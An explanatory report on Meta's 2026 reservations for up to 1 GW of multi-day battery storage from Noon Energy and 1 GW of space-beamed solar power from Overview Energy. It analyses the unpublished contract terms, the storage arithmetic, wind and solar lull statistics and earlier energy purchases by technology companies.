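# Meta's agreements with Noon Energy and Overview Energy for multi-day storage and solar power from space

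## The two agreements and the terms needed to judge them

In April 2026 Meta signed agreements with two young American energy companies whose technology might one day help power the data centres where it trains and runs artificial intelligence. Noon Energy makes a battery designed to discharge for days at a time. Overview Energy plans to collect sunlight on satellites and beam it down to solar farms so that they can generate electricity after dark. Neither company had a commercial plant running when Meta signed.

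On 21 April, Noon Energy (2026) announced the first of the two agreements, under which Meta would reserve up to 1 gigawatt (GW) of storage, able to hold 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy. Noon will start with a project of 25 megawatts (MW) and 2.5 GWh, which it plans to finish by 2028. It will begin deliveries under the larger supply contract only if that project succeeds.

On 27 April Overview Energy (2026) and Meta announced a capacity reservation, an agreement that gives a buyer early or preferred access to future output, often subject to conditions. The reservation covers up to 1 GW from satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite circles the Earth at the same rate as the Earth rotates. Overview plans a first demonstration in orbit in 2028 and expects to deliver commercial power in 2030. Meta's post on both deals, *Powering AI, Strengthening the Grid*, is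 less definite, stating that delivery could start as early as 2030 if the demonstration succeeds.

Much has to happen before either agreement supplies a data centre. Noon has to build the 25 MW project and get it working, and because a battery doesn't generate power, somebody also has to provide the solar or wind power to charge it. Overview has to launch its satellites. Its home page, *Space energy for Earth*, lists a transfer of energy from low Earth orbit (a few hundred to about 2,000 km up) for 2028. A transfer from geosynchronous orbit and then the full constellation of satellites are to follow, but neither has a date. If the 2028 demonstration is on time, Overview will have about two years to go from a test in the lower orbit to a paid service from the higher one.

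### The two companies

Chris Graves, Noon's chief executive, is a former NASA scientist who worked on a Mars rover, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Aramco Ventures among investors in ex-NASA scientist’s long-duration carbon-oxygen battery*. He co-founded the company in 2018, and it is now based in Palo Alto, California. Its largest known funding round raised $28 million from investors including the venture arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco. By October 2025, Noon had raised $33 million in investment and $13 million in grants, according to a summary for prospective investors, FII Institute's *Noon Energy Investor Briefing FII9 Fundraising Roadshow* (2025). Six months later, when it announced the Meta deal, Noon said it had raised more than $45 million, about the same total. No later round seems to have become public by early December 2026.

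$45 million is not much for a company with a prospective 100 GWh order. It comes to 45 cents per kilowatt-hour of storage, and no battery on the market is nearly that cheap, so Noon will need other funding for the full build. Canary Media's *Noon Energy raises $28M for a whole new kind of long-duration storage* reported that when Noon closed that round, its rival Form Energy, the leading contender in batteries that last 100 hours or more, had raised $650 million in two years.

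Noon has run two pilots, one before the Meta deal and one after. In January 2026 Noon Energy (2026) reported that a containerised system had operated for thousands of hours. On 2 December it announced a second pilot, in East Palo Alto, which Bonner (2026), in *‘Multi-day’ energy storage startup Noon Energy deploys first commercial-scale ESS in California*, described as its first at commercial scale. On 13 August it agreed with Sabanci Renewables, a solar and wind developer, to work on projects of up to 1 GW for AI infrastructure in the United States. A sister company of Sabanci Renewables is an investor in Noon and helped arrange the agreement, according to Bonner (2026), in *‘Multi-day’ energy storage startup Noon Energy makes 1GW US AI infrastructure deployment*. Noon has gigawatt-scale plans with two partners but has not yet finished a 25 MW project.

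Overview is younger than Noon and, on the public figures, has raised less money. According to *Overview Energy*, a profile by Engine Ventures, one of its investors, its founders in 2022 were Marc Berte, who had worked on space hardware at Raytheon and Vast Space, and Andrew Cantino, who came from physics and large software systems. The company works from Ashburn, Virginia, in the middle of one of the country's densest clusters of data centres. It stayed out of public view until December 2025, when it announced that it had sent power from a moving aircraft to a receiver 5 km below (Overview Energy, 2025). New Atlas' *This startup raised millions to beam solar power from space after dark* dates the flight to November.

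By then Overview had raised $20 million, according to Payload's *Overview Energy Emerges From Stealth*, and there is no sign of a later round. It plans to use thousands of satellites, each about the size of two football fields. In May 2026, nine days after the Meta announcement, Overview Energy (2026) reported a first contract from the US Air Force. The contract is to define how space solar power could support military operations, so it is closer to a study than to a sale of electricity.

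Overview also changed its leadership during the year. Berte spoke as chief executive in the April release, and MCJ's *Space Solar*, a podcast episode that discusses the Meta agreement, still gives him that title. By September, Darko Filipi and Abdullah Al-Shakarchi were co-chief executives, according to *This far-out idea could enable solar panels to work at night* (2026), a Washington Post article that ChinaTechNews.com republished. Overview does not appear to have announced the change or given a reason for it. Founders step back from running companies for many reasons, so the change alone is weak evidence about the technology, but it does mean that new leaders are now responsible for delivering the 2028 demonstration.

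### Power, energy and the hundred hours

The agreements involve two units that are easy to confuse. A gigawatt measures power, the rate at which electricity flows. A gigawatt-hour measures energy, and is the amount that one gigawatt of power delivers in an hour. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks to Power Data Centers With Energy Beamed From Space* (2026). A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts.

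A battery needs both numbers, because dividing the energy by the power gives the time it can run flat out:

- the full reservation: 100 GWh ÷ 1 GW = 100 hours
- the first project: 2.5 GWh ÷ 25 MW = 2,500 MWh ÷ 25 MW = 100 hours

Multi-day storage can discharge at full power for about 100 hours (four days and four hours) or longer. Noon calls it ultra-long-duration storage. The first project has a fortieth of the full reservation's power and a fortieth of its energy, so both have the same duration.

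A battery's energy capacity limits how much electricity it can deliver on one charge, and its power rating limits how fast it can deliver it. Noon's first project would store 2.5 GWh, which a data centre campus drawing 1 GW would use in two and a half hours. But the battery could deliver at most 25 MW, so it would cover 2.5% of the campus's demand for four days.

The Overview announcement includes a figure for power, "up to 1 GW", but none for energy, which also depends on how many hours a year the beam would arrive. One gigawatt would yield 8,760 GWh if it arrived every hour of the year, and 4,380 GWh if it arrived for half the hours, roughly the nights. The two deals also shouldn't be added together as 2 GW of supply for Meta, because only Overview would add electricity to the grid. Noon's battery would return electricity that another plant had already generated, minus losses that could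 be small or large.

### Capacity factor, firm power and round-trip efficiency

A plant's capacity factor is its actual output over a period divided by what it would have produced at full power throughout. In an on-stage interview with Garfinkle (2026), in *Sunrun and Overview Energy CEOs say the answer to AI’s energy problem*, Al-Shakarchi said gas plants are roughly "60, 70% utilized", depending on the place. Solar farms have much lower capacity factors because of night and cloud. The September article reports that Overview's beams could more than triple the energy from a conventional solar farm. Since no plant can exceed 100%, such a farm must now have a capacity factor below a third. Overview hopes to sell energy to fill the farm's idle hours.

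Firm power is electricity that a buyer can count on at any hour, whatever the weather. It is always less than the rated power of the solar or wind farm that supplies it. For its December pilot, Noon intends to connect the battery to a 1 MW solar farm. Bonner says that with 10 MWh of storage, the pair would provide 50 kW of firm power all year round, or one-twentieth of the solar farm's rated power.

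Part of that ratio arises because a solar farm's average output is well below its rated capacity. If the farm had a capacity factor of 25% (an assumption, since Noon has given no figure for the site), its average output would be 250 kW, still five times the firm 50 kW. Some of the difference would be lost in the battery, and some would probably be summer surplus that a 10 MWh store cannot keep until winter, since it holds only 200 hours of supply at 50 kW. The ratio comes from one small pilot, and a large project with both wind and solar could need much less generating capacity for each unit of firm power. Even so, a claim of "1 GW of firm power" is hard to judge without knowing how many gigawatts of panels and turbines are needed to supply it.

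Round-trip efficiency is the share of the electricity put into storage that comes back out. At 80%, a battery would need 125 GWh of charging to deliver 100 GWh. At 50%, it would need 200 GWh. (Both percentages are illustrative, not claims about Noon.) The extra 75 GWh would run a 1 GW data centre for a little over three days, and somebody must pay to build more solar or wind farms to supply it. Poor efficiency matters less when the charging power is surplus that would otherwise go to waste, or when the battery discharges a few times a year rather than every night.

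### Why a steady load fits badly with sun and wind

A data centre runs day and night, and its demand changes little with the weather. One that draws a constant 100 MW uses 2.4 GWh a day. A solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% would need a rating of 400 MW to produce that much on an average day. Around midday it would produce up to 300 MW more than the data centre could use, and at night it would produce nothing.

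The overnight shortfall is regular and fairly small. The data centre would use 1.4 GWh during a 14-hour winter night, and the panels could start recharging the storage the next morning. Four days of dull, still weather without useful solar or wind power would leave a gap of up to 9.6 GWh, with little surplus power to recharge the storage during that time. Building more panels nearby would be of limited help because the same cloud would reduce their output too.

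Lithium-ion batteries, now common on the grid, can cover the evening and, at greater expense, the night. Canary Media reported that they become prohibitively expensive for much longer periods. Each extra hour requires another hour's worth of cells, and the cells bought for the fourth day of a lull in sun and wind would sit unused for most of the year. Engine Ventures makes a similar argument in support of Overview, saying that enough storage for every dark, windless hour would take enormous amounts of land, materials and capital. Engine Ventures and Noon both have a commercial interest in this argument, but the calculation does not depend on their claims.

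Most data centres avoid the problem by drawing on the grid, where gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants make up for missing sun and wind. But Noon told investors in 2025 that a company can build a data centre in months and then may wait up to seven years for a grid connection. That figure is a maximum, and it comes from a company whose product benefits from the delay. Still, connection delays explain the appeal of a battery that could make an off-grid solar farm reliable, and of a beam that would get more power from solar farms already connected to the grid.

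Whether either system will do this for Meta depends first on the contracts, including what Meta has committed to buy and what it can walk away from if a demonstration fails. It also depends on whether each system would cover an ordinary night or a week of low generation. Judging the Noon deal requires knowing how the battery turns electricity into fuel and back, how much energy it loses in the process, and whether pilots of tens of kilowatts are a fair guide to a 25 MW system. Judging the Overview deal requires knowing how light from 36,000 km up would become electricity at a solar farm, how much a test from an aircraft at 5 km proves about that, and whether regulators would consider the beam safe enough to license. Either system could work and still cost too much. Meta also has other power sources under contract, so the final question is what these two would add.

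## What Meta has promised and what it has not

Neither contract is public. Meta, Noon and Overview put out three announcements in April, and reporters learned a little more by asking questions. Together, these sources indicate that Meta has the right to buy up to a stated amount from each company, which is a narrower claim than most headlines made. Nobody has announced a minimum that Meta must buy.

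### What Noon has to do first

Noon Energy announced "plans" for up to 1 GW of storage, under an agreement to "reserve up to" that amount. Only the first project has both a size and a date. Unless the unpublished contract also sets a minimum, Meta could take 50 MW, or nothing after the first project, and still honour the agreement.

Noon wrote that it will begin deliveries under "a 1 GW / 100 GWh supply contract" after "the success of that project". This leaves unclear whether the larger contract exists yet. Noon and Meta may have signed one that takes effect when the first project works, or they may only intend to negotiate one. In December Bonner still referred to "the 100GWh supply contract", as if the companies had signed it, while Energy Monitor wrote that they "expect to proceed" with a larger arrangement. A signed contract would probably fix a price and a delivery schedule, and Meta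 would need grounds to leave it. If there is only an intention, Meta could withdraw in 2028 even if the battery worked, for example because lithium-ion batteries had become cheap enough.

Accounts of the condition also vary. Noon made the larger deliveries depend on the first project's success, but Power Magazine's *Meta Secures Power from Noon Energy to Serve Data Centers* says they follow once that project is online. A battery can be online and still waste more energy than its maker expected or wear out early. The two companies could define success as a number of hours at full power, a minimum efficiency, a year of reliable running or a cost per kilowatt-hour. Noon has not said which, or who decides. The choice could change the timetable considerably. If Meta wants to see a full year of operation, which would be reasonable for equipment meant to cover rare lulls in sun and wind, and the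 battery is finished in late 2028, the larger order would not go ahead until late 2029.

The first project's completion date is slightly uncertain. Noon scheduled completion "by 2028" and Meta expects it "in 2028", so the two dates could be as much as a year apart. Meta also describes the project more modestly than Noon does, calling it a "pilot demonstration". Noon said in April that it would soon begin developing the project, but Energy-Storage.News' *Meta reserves up to 100GWh of US ‘multi-day’ energy storage* pointed out that it gave no detailed timeline.

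It is also unclear what Meta would be buying. Noon's phrase "delivering systems" suggests a sale of equipment, in which case Meta or a developer working for it would own the batteries and have to find solar or wind power to charge them. For Noon's August agreement with Sabanci Renewables, by contrast, Bonner reported that the projects will use power purchase agreements or contracts for capacity. Nobody has said who will pay for or own the 25 MW project with Meta.

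### What Overview has given Meta

The joint release from Overview Energy and Meta describes "early access" to up to 1 GW and "rights" to future capacity. Both phrases would fit an option, which its holder can use or let lapse. Latitude Media's *Meta makes a bid for space-based solar* called the deal a pre-order that puts Meta first in line if and when the satellites are fully operational. Pre-orders usually have a known price and often require a deposit, but Meta declined to tell Latitude Media whether it had paid anything upfront or what it expected the power to cost.

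Latitude Media also asked whether Meta was counting this gigawatt in its plans for powering data centres. Meta answered that it was still evaluating how it would deploy the energy. A buyer that needed a gigawatt in 2030 to keep a particular campus running would presumably know where the power was going, so Meta seems to have been treating Overview's power as a possible extra in April.

Delivery depends on several technical milestones, and only the first, the demonstration from low Earth orbit, has a date. The Next Web's *Meta signs a deal to beam solar energy from space* puts it in January 2028. It is unknown whether Meta gains or loses any rights if the demonstration is late or only partly works. The companies also have not said how long the reservation lasts, which matters because the dates are not firm. The release gives 2030 as the expected start of commercial power, but Overview Energy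 says on its website that it aims for grid-scale power "by the early 2030s", so the first delivery could come in 2031 or 2032.

The size of the reservation is also uncertain, because a gigawatt could mean the light arriving at a solar farm or the electricity leaving it. If the farm's panels converted half of the light, for example, a gigawatt of light would yield 500 MW of electricity. Overview has introduced a unit called the "megawatt-photon", which The Next Web defines as the light power required to generate a megawatt of electricity. Neither company has said that the agreement uses this unit, but if it does, Meta has reserved enough light to generate a gigawatt of electricity.

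It is also unclear whether Noon's capacity figure means stored energy or usable energy. Energy-Storage.News noted that Noon has not disclosed how far its battery can discharge without damage, and suspected that it could not run down to zero. If a battery rated at 2.5 GWh had to keep a fifth of its charge in reserve, it would deliver 2 GWh, enough to run at 25 MW for 80 hours instead of 100. A contract would normally specify which kind of energy the rating refers to.

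Overview's design also requires a solar farm owner to receive the near-infrared beam, generate electricity from it and sell the power. Until an owner signs, Meta has a claim on the light but no public agreement to buy the electricity. The companies have not named a farm or explained how its owner would earn money. Meta has contracts for more than 30 GW of clean and renewable energy, and some of the solar farms among them might serve as receivers, but that is a guess.

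### How the descriptions differ

In its own post, Meta used stronger language than its suppliers did. It wrote that it would "deploy" up to 1 GW with each company and called the Noon agreement one of the industry's largest "commitments" to this kind of storage. Later in the post, it used "reserved" and "capacity reservation" and described both technologies as early. The passages are consistent if "deploy" describes what Meta hopes will happen and "reserved" describes what it has signed.

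Some press coverage made the agreements sound firmer still. Rigzone's *Meta Agrees Offtakes with Space Solar, Long-Duration Storage Startups* used "offtakes", a term for contracts to take a plant's output, in its headline, but the article refers to a "potential purchase". Power Magazine's headline described Meta as securing power from a battery company, which will store power but not generate it. Singh reported for Reuters that Meta had signed an agreement to secure power by the end of the decade, then gave the more exact wording, early access, two paragraphs later. Bloomberg reported that Meta had "clinched a deal" but also called Overview's power plant "still hypothetical". Jones (2026) came closest to the known terms in *Meta looks to novel technologies to power AI data centres*, writing that Meta was "looking to secure" up to 1 GW.

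Meta has no known obligation to buy the capacity reported in the headlines, and neither supplier has a known obligation to deliver it.

### What is missing

Quartz (2026) reported that neither Meta nor Overview had given details of their deal's financial structure, and Noon has been no more forthcoming about its own. For both agreements, the public still lacks:

- the price, or a formula for setting one later
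- any prepayment or reservation fee, and whether Meta could get it back
- any minimum purchase
- penalties if the supplier is late, or if Meta withdraws
- the test of success, and who applies it
- the sites: where Noon's first battery will stand, and which solar farms will receive Overview's beam
- the point of measurement: usable or stored energy for Noon, light or electricity for Overview

An ordinary power contract covers most of this. The Utah Public Service Commission has a redacted copy of Williams Field Services Group's *Amended and Restated Power Purchase Agreement* (2026), for a site at Eagle Mountain, on file. Its table of contents lists articles on the contract's term, the conditions that must be met before it takes effect, the consequences of ending it, the energy to be bought, the delivery point and the metering requirements. Articles like the last two would settle how to count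 Overview's gigawatt.

Companies often keep prices confidential, so the lack of a published price is weak evidence about the deals. The lack of any mention of funding may be more informative, because Meta and its partners have disclosed funding elsewhere. When Meta made an agreement with the nuclear developer TerraPower, the announcement stated that Meta would provide funding to support deployment, with the first units as early as 2032. World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* reports that Meta is supporting early development of two reactors and has rights to energy from up to six more. Noon and Overview are small companies that would benefit from publicizing a large payment from Meta. It seems more likely than not that Meta has paid them little or nothing so far, though it could have reasons to keep a deposit confidential.

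### Who loses if the technology fails

A company that wants electricity from an unproven technology can commit to buying or funding it in several ways, which differ mainly in how much the company pays before the technology works. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, but individual contracts vary, and buyers often combine two or three forms.

| Form of purchase | What the buyer commits | Who bears the loss if the technology fails |
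|---|---|---|
| Capacity reservation | Little or no money, in return for early access | The supplier's investors; the buyer loses any fee |
| Power purchase agreement | Payment for electricity as it arrives | The plant's owners and lenders; the buyer has to find other power |
| Tolling agreement | A fee for the use of a working plant, often with the buyer supplying its fuel or charging power | The plant's owners and lenders, as long as payment starts only when the plant works |
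| Equipment order | Payments in stages for machines | The buyer may lose its deposits, and after accepting the machines it relies on the warranty |
| Prepayment | Cash before delivery | The buyer, who becomes a creditor of the supplier |
| Equity | Cash for a share of the company | The buyer, up to the value of its stake |

Based on public information, the Overview deal belongs in the top row. The Noon deal also starts there, but may become an equipment order if the first project succeeds. The Next Web concluded that if Overview fails, Meta will have lost only the cost of signing. That is right if Meta has made no large prepayment and is not planning a data centre around the power. That cost would be negligible in an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, as Latitude Media noted.

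The terms that protect Meta also limit how much the agreements can help its suppliers. A developer with a firm power purchase agreement can borrow against the predictable income it provides. The geothermal company Fervo Energy did something similar for Cape Station, its Utah power plant. In March 2026, Fervo said the plant was fully contracted through power purchase agreements and that it had obtained non-recourse financing, in which lenders can claim the project's assets and revenue but not the rest of the company's. Lenders had long thought such loans were not possible for the first plant of its kind.

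A reservation for "up to" 1 GW with no minimum gives a lender no guaranteed revenue to lend against. It may still impress investors because it shows that a large customer is interested, but neither company appears to have raised new money because of it so far. Noon will need far more money than it has to build even the first 2.5 GWh. If Meta has privately agreed to pay for the first project, Noon's position is much better than it looks from outside.

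Even a firmer contract would not show that the technology works. On 30 September 2026 Virtus Solis, another space solar company, announced a 20-year power purchase agreement with Brae Systems, which plans undersea data centres. The agreement specifies 100 MW, 876,000 megawatt-hours a year and a receiving station in Illinois, with an option to expand to 250 MW. That is far more detail than Meta and Overview have given. But 876,000 megawatt-hours is what 100 MW would produce in a year with no outages, and Virtus Solis will not hold its first public technical demonstration until March 2027. If the plant is never built, Brae will presumably pay nothing, so it could sign for a large amount at little risk.

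### How earlier purchases have turned out

Technology companies have made early purchases from several energy start-ups, and Google's agreement with Fervo has the longest record. Fervo fractures hot rock deep underground and circulates water through it to collect the heat. Google signed in May 2021 and expected the first power in 2022, but the pilot plant in Nevada began supplying the grid in late 2023, about a year late, with roughly 3.5 MW.

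Google then bought more in two ways. For its Nevada data centres, it agreed to take 115 MW through the local utility, NV Energy, under a special rate. Data Center Dynamics' *Google buys 115MW of geothermal energy to power Nevada data centers* explains that NV Energy buys the power from Fervo and supplies it to Google, an arrangement that Google says gives utilities upfront funds to invest in new technology. Google pays a premium so that the utility's other customers do not bear the cost, according to ThinkGeoEnergy's *Nevada approves first-of-its-kind geothermal power supply agreement*. State regulators approved the rate, as required. Latitude Media's *The Clean Transition Tariff won approval in Nevada* connects the arrangement with Fervo's Corsac Station, and the Public Utilities Commission of Nevada's *Renewable Energy Projects Approved and/or Permitted by the PUCN* lists a 115 MW Corsac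 project with a date of 2030.

In Utah, Google signed an ordinary power purchase agreement for 396 MW from an expansion of Cape Station. JPT's *Fervo, Google Sign 396-MW Agreement* reports that the expansion should come online in 2028. The first phase, which will supply other customers, has kept to its schedule so far. In 2023 Canary Media reported that Cape Station would start delivering power in 2026, and in June 2026 Fervo Energy (2026) still expected first power in the last quarter of the year. Output should reach about 100 MW by early 2027.

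If Fervo manages that, it will have grown nearly 30-fold, from 3.5 MW to 100 MW, in a little over three years. It built on the oil industry's drilling methods and raised $2.2 billion when it went public in 2026. Noon would have to grow 40-fold after its first project to fill Meta's reservation. At Fervo's pace, and with comparable funding, that would take until about 2032.

The closest comparison for Noon is its rival Form Energy, whose iron-air batteries store energy by rusting and un-rusting iron. In 2020 Form and Great River Energy, a Minnesota power cooperative, announced a first project of about 1 MW that they expected to have running by the end of 2023, but they did not break ground until August 2024. The delay has not deterred larger buyers. Energy-Storage.News reported that Google would use 30 GWh of Form's batteries at a data centre in Pine Island, Minnesota, where the utility Xcel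 Energy will install them, and that the data centre developer Crusoe had signed a supply agreement for another 12 GWh. Both deals date from early 2026, so they show demand for multi-day storage but not yet whether Form can deliver it.

The Italian company Energy Dome stores energy by compressing carbon dioxide into a liquid and later letting it expand through a turbine. Google took a stake in the company in July 2025 while it evaluated the technology. In June 2026 it signed a tolling agreement for the whole output of a 23 MW, 200 MWh plant in Ireland that should open in 2028 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Energy Dome’s second CO2 Battery project with Google will secure carbon-free energy*). When Google signed, a plant of almost the same size had been running in Sardinia for a year, with the utility Engie as its customer. This is the safest of the purchases described here because the design is already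 working. The Irish plant would also run for under nine hours at full power, so it solves an easier problem than Noon's multi-day storage.

The fusion agreements carry more technical risk. In May 2023, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity from Helion's first fusion plant, which is due to start in 2028 and reach at least 50 MW after a year. Helion bears part of the risk of delay because it agreed to pay penalties if it fails to deliver. It began work at the site in Washington state in July 2025. In June 2025, Google agreed to buy 200 MW from Commonwealth Fusion Systems' first commercial plant, planned for Virginia in the early 2030s, and increased its investment in the company. Jones cites Google's agreement as another example of technology companies backing unproven energy sources.

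Only two delivery dates in this small group had clearly passed by December 2026: 2022 for Fervo's pilot and 2023 for Form's first battery. Fervo missed its date by about a year and Form by longer. Both projects were tiny compared with what Meta has reserved. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, and the sample leans towards companies that survived long enough to sign larger deals. Still, if Noon's 25 MW project slips as much as Fervo's pilot did, it will be finished in 2029, and deliveries under the larger contract will start later still. Overview has even less slack in its schedule for 2030.

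## Which gaps in supply each deal could fill

A data centre that runs on solar power is short of electricity every night, when there are several cloudy days in a row, and for much of the winter. Wind farms help with all three, but the wind can drop for days. If Noon and Overview both deliver on time, they would mostly address different gaps.

Night is the easiest gap to plan for because it is short and regular. Multi-day lulls are harder because nobody knows far ahead when they will come or how long they will last. Winter is predictable, but it lasts so long that the shortfall can be many times larger.

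### How often the wind and sun fail

The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC) sets reliability rules for the state's grid. Its *2030 State Scenario Lull Frequency* (2024) applies 22 years of weather data to the wind and solar farms New York might have in 2030. It defines a lull as a period when average output is below 10% of capacity. The table gives the average number of lulls per year.

| Source of power | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
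|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 88 | 41 | 25 | 18 |
| Onshore wind | 75 | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| Offshore wind | 41 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| All three combined | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A data centre that relied only on New York solar farms would face a four-day lull about 18 times a year. One that could draw on the whole mix would have faced none in 22 years, but the mix includes offshore wind, which is unavailable in most of the country.

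The solar figures partly reflect the season, because New York's panels produce so little in winter that output stays below the threshold for weeks at a time. NYSRC's *Renewable Lulls* (2025) puts the longest solar lulls at more than 1,200 hours, or 50 days.

In *Standardized benchmark of historical compound wind and solar energy droughts*, Bracken, Voisin and colleagues (2024) simulated 40 years of wind and solar output in 15 US grid regions and looked for periods when both were in the lowest tenth of their usual range for that week of the year. Counting by the day, they found two to six such periods a year, depending on the region. The longest lasted six days, in California, and none in the Pacific Northwest lasted more than about two. Because they compared each week with the same week in other years, their count leaves out the ordinary winter decline.

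They also found that about half of these lulls coincided with high demand, compared with the tenth expected by chance. Some of this overlap results from their method, because they measured demand after subtracting wind and solar output, which raises the figure during a lull. Frequent overlap would make it harder for a data centre to rely on the grid when wind and solar output is low.

The battery size needed also depends on how far output falls during lulls. *A multi-decadal analysis of U.S. and Canadian wind and solar energy droughts* (Wilczak, Akish and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from 64 years of weather, for a mix in which wind and solar each supply half the energy. In New York, the worst single day produced about 12% of the long-run average, the worst ten days 35% and the worst 30 days 60%. For the contiguous United States as a whole, the figures were about 40%, 60% and 70%, because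 some regions have wind or sun when others don't. The worst spells came when temperatures were around freezing, rather than in extreme cold or heat.

### A four-day lull at a 1 GW data centre

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 1 GW from solar and wind farms, and their output falls to 20% of what it needs for four days:

- energy needed: 1 GW × 96 hours = 96 GWh
- energy generated: 0.2 GW × 96 hours = 19.2 GWh
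- energy missing: 76.8 GWh

Noon's full 100 GWh would cover this and leave 23.2 GWh, enough for another 29 hours at the same rate, if the battery is fully charged when the lull starts. If the 100 GWh is stored rather than usable energy, losing more than 23% of it on discharge would leave the data centre short of power.

Solar and wind farms also have to generate the energy beforehand, plus whatever the battery will lose. The amount depends on the round-trip efficiency:

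- at 40%: 76.8 ÷ 0.40 = 192 GWh
- at 60%: 76.8 ÷ 0.60 = 128 GWh
- at 85%: 76.8 ÷ 0.85 = about 90 GWh

Charging the battery over the previous 30 days would take an average surplus of 267 MW at 40% efficiency, 178 MW at 60% or 125 MW at 85%, on top of the 1 GW the data centre uses. If a second lull came a week after the first, the battery would still be mostly empty.

If the farms' average output just matches the data centre's demand, the New York figures from Wilczak and colleagues suggest that this example is close to the worst four days in 64 years. But those figures are averages over a whole state, and a data centre supplied by two or three farms under the same cloud would have bad spells more often.

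Longer lulls are less deep but cause a larger total shortfall. New York's worst ten days would leave the data centre short by 156 GWh, and its worst 30 days by 288 GWh, so a 100 GWh battery could not cover either. Extra panels and turbines would help much more with a weak month than with a very bad week. Building 50% more generation would cut the 30-day shortfall to 72 GWh, but the ten-day shortfall only to 114 GWh.

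European modelling also suggests that much more storage is needed. In *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe*, Kittel, Roth and Schill (2026) designed a fully renewable European power system to survive the worst of 35 winters. (A "Dunkelflaute" is a dark, windless spell.) The system needed storage equal to 7% of a year's electricity demand. At the same proportion, a 1 GW data centre would need about 600 GWh, six times Meta's reservation. The comparison is rough because Europe's demand peaks in winter and a data centre's does not.

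### Why lithium-ion batteries usually cover hours

Most American grid batteries run for two to four hours, and the country has essentially no long-duration storage that can respond quickly, according to *Market Success of Short-Duration Batteries Paves the Way for Longer-Lasting Storage* (Wamsted, 2026). *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) describes a 50 MW, four-hour battery that Meta is deploying beside a solar farm in New Mexico.

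A lithium-ion battery can run for days if its owner discharges it slowly, but the owner then pays for power capacity that the data centre can't use. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) takes a pack that delivers 60 MW for four hours, or 240 MWh, as the current commercial standard. Filling the 76.8 GWh gap would take 320 of these packs, which together could deliver 19.2 GW, 24 times the 0.8 GW that is missing.

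A battery that covers the night can earn money 365 times a year, while one that covers multi-day lulls might discharge fully ten times. Each kilowatt-hour of the second battery's capacity would have to earn about 36 times as much per use to bring in the same income.

For storage that can discharge for 100 hours, the cost of holding energy matters far more than the cost of delivering power. Multi-day systems are designed to separate the two, so that adding hours requires more of a cheap storage material but no more power equipment.

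Extra hours of storage can bring little benefit if the problem is an unreliable grid. *Reliability-based Sizing of Energy Storage for Large Load Integration* (2026) models a grid with large AI data centres and finds that extending batteries from four hours to eight barely changes how often outages happen or how long they last. The longer batteries do substantially reduce the energy that customers go without.

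### When multi-day storage lowers the cost of power

In *The Design Space for Long-duration Energy Storage in Decarbonized Power Systems* (Nature Energy, 2021), Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues tested 1,280 combinations of cost and efficiency for long-duration storage. They used a model to find the cheapest set of power plants and storage that could meet demand in every hour of a year, on grids resembling those of New England and Texas. Long-duration storage competed with lithium-ion batteries and with one kind of firm low-carbon plant at a time: nuclear, gas with carbon capture, or plants burning hydrogen made from natural gas.

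With performance that known technologies might reach, long-duration storage cut total system costs by up to 35–40% when nuclear was the only firm alternative. When the alternative was gas with carbon capture or hydrogen, storage that could be built anywhere saved 10–15% at most. Noon's battery presumably counts as storage that can be built anywhere, since it doesn't need a cavern or a mountain reservoir.

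In the cases with the largest savings, the storage could run for 100 to 650 hours, and its least-used part went through fewer than ten cycles a year. Storage capacity had to cost $20 per kilowatt-hour or less to save even 10%. Discharge efficiency mattered about twice as much as charging efficiency, because discharge losses require a bigger store as well as more power to fill it.

These results assume a grid with no carbon emissions. A grid that can still burn ordinary gas during a lull needs much less multi-day storage, and most American data centres are on such a grid. The model also uses the combined demand of all customers, which rises and falls, whereas a data centre's demand is nearly flat.

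*The value of long-duration energy storage under various grid conditions*, a later modelling study of a zero-emission grid in the western United States, finds long storage most valuable where wind supplies most of the power or hydropower is declining. Efficiency also affects how much a buyer could pay. According to *Path to future markets*, a 100-hour system with 30% round-trip efficiency could win 1% of California's market in 2045 if its power equipment cost about as much as a lithium-ion battery of the same power rating. At 70% efficiency, the equipment could cost more than twice as much and the system could still win that share.

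There is less evidence for data centres. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) models a 1 GW AI data centre with no grid connection. Adding hydrogen storage saves $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone, or about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour the data centre uses. But the model keeps the hydrogen in underground salt caverns, which are cheap enough to store summer energy for winter. A 100-hour battery could not do that, so the result is weak evidence of what Noon's storage would save.

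Newkirk and colleagues offer some evidence that data centres can manage without multi-day storage. They modelled off-grid sites with solar panels and ordinary lithium-ion batteries, sized to be as reliable as the alternatives. These sites were rarely the cheapest source of energy, but they were quick to build. When the researchers included the value of the computing that a slower option would delay, the best version had the lowest cost in 85% of US locations.

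The same reasoning could favour Noon if its battery let a site open sooner. Dharik Mallapragada, one of Sepulveda's co-authors, says in NYU's *Data Centers Embrace Weird, New Energy Storage* that AI companies will accept expensive storage that utilities reject, because computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses.

### Where the two deals differ

Overview's beam is best suited to clear nights. If it delivered 1 GW of electricity from dusk to dawn, it would cover the whole nightly gap of a 1 GW data centre. Lithium-ion batteries already fill that gap, so Overview has to compete with a mature product.

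Overview's beam would fail in a cloudy lull. *Satellite data supports solar energy forecasts*, from the US weather satellite programme GOES-R, explains that low clouds reflect much of the sunlight back to space. They would scatter the beam's near-infrared light in much the same way, so the solar farm would lose its sunlight by day and the beam by night. Overview could switch the beam to a clearer site, but the grid would then have to carry the power to the data centre. The beam would be more useful in a clear, windless lull.

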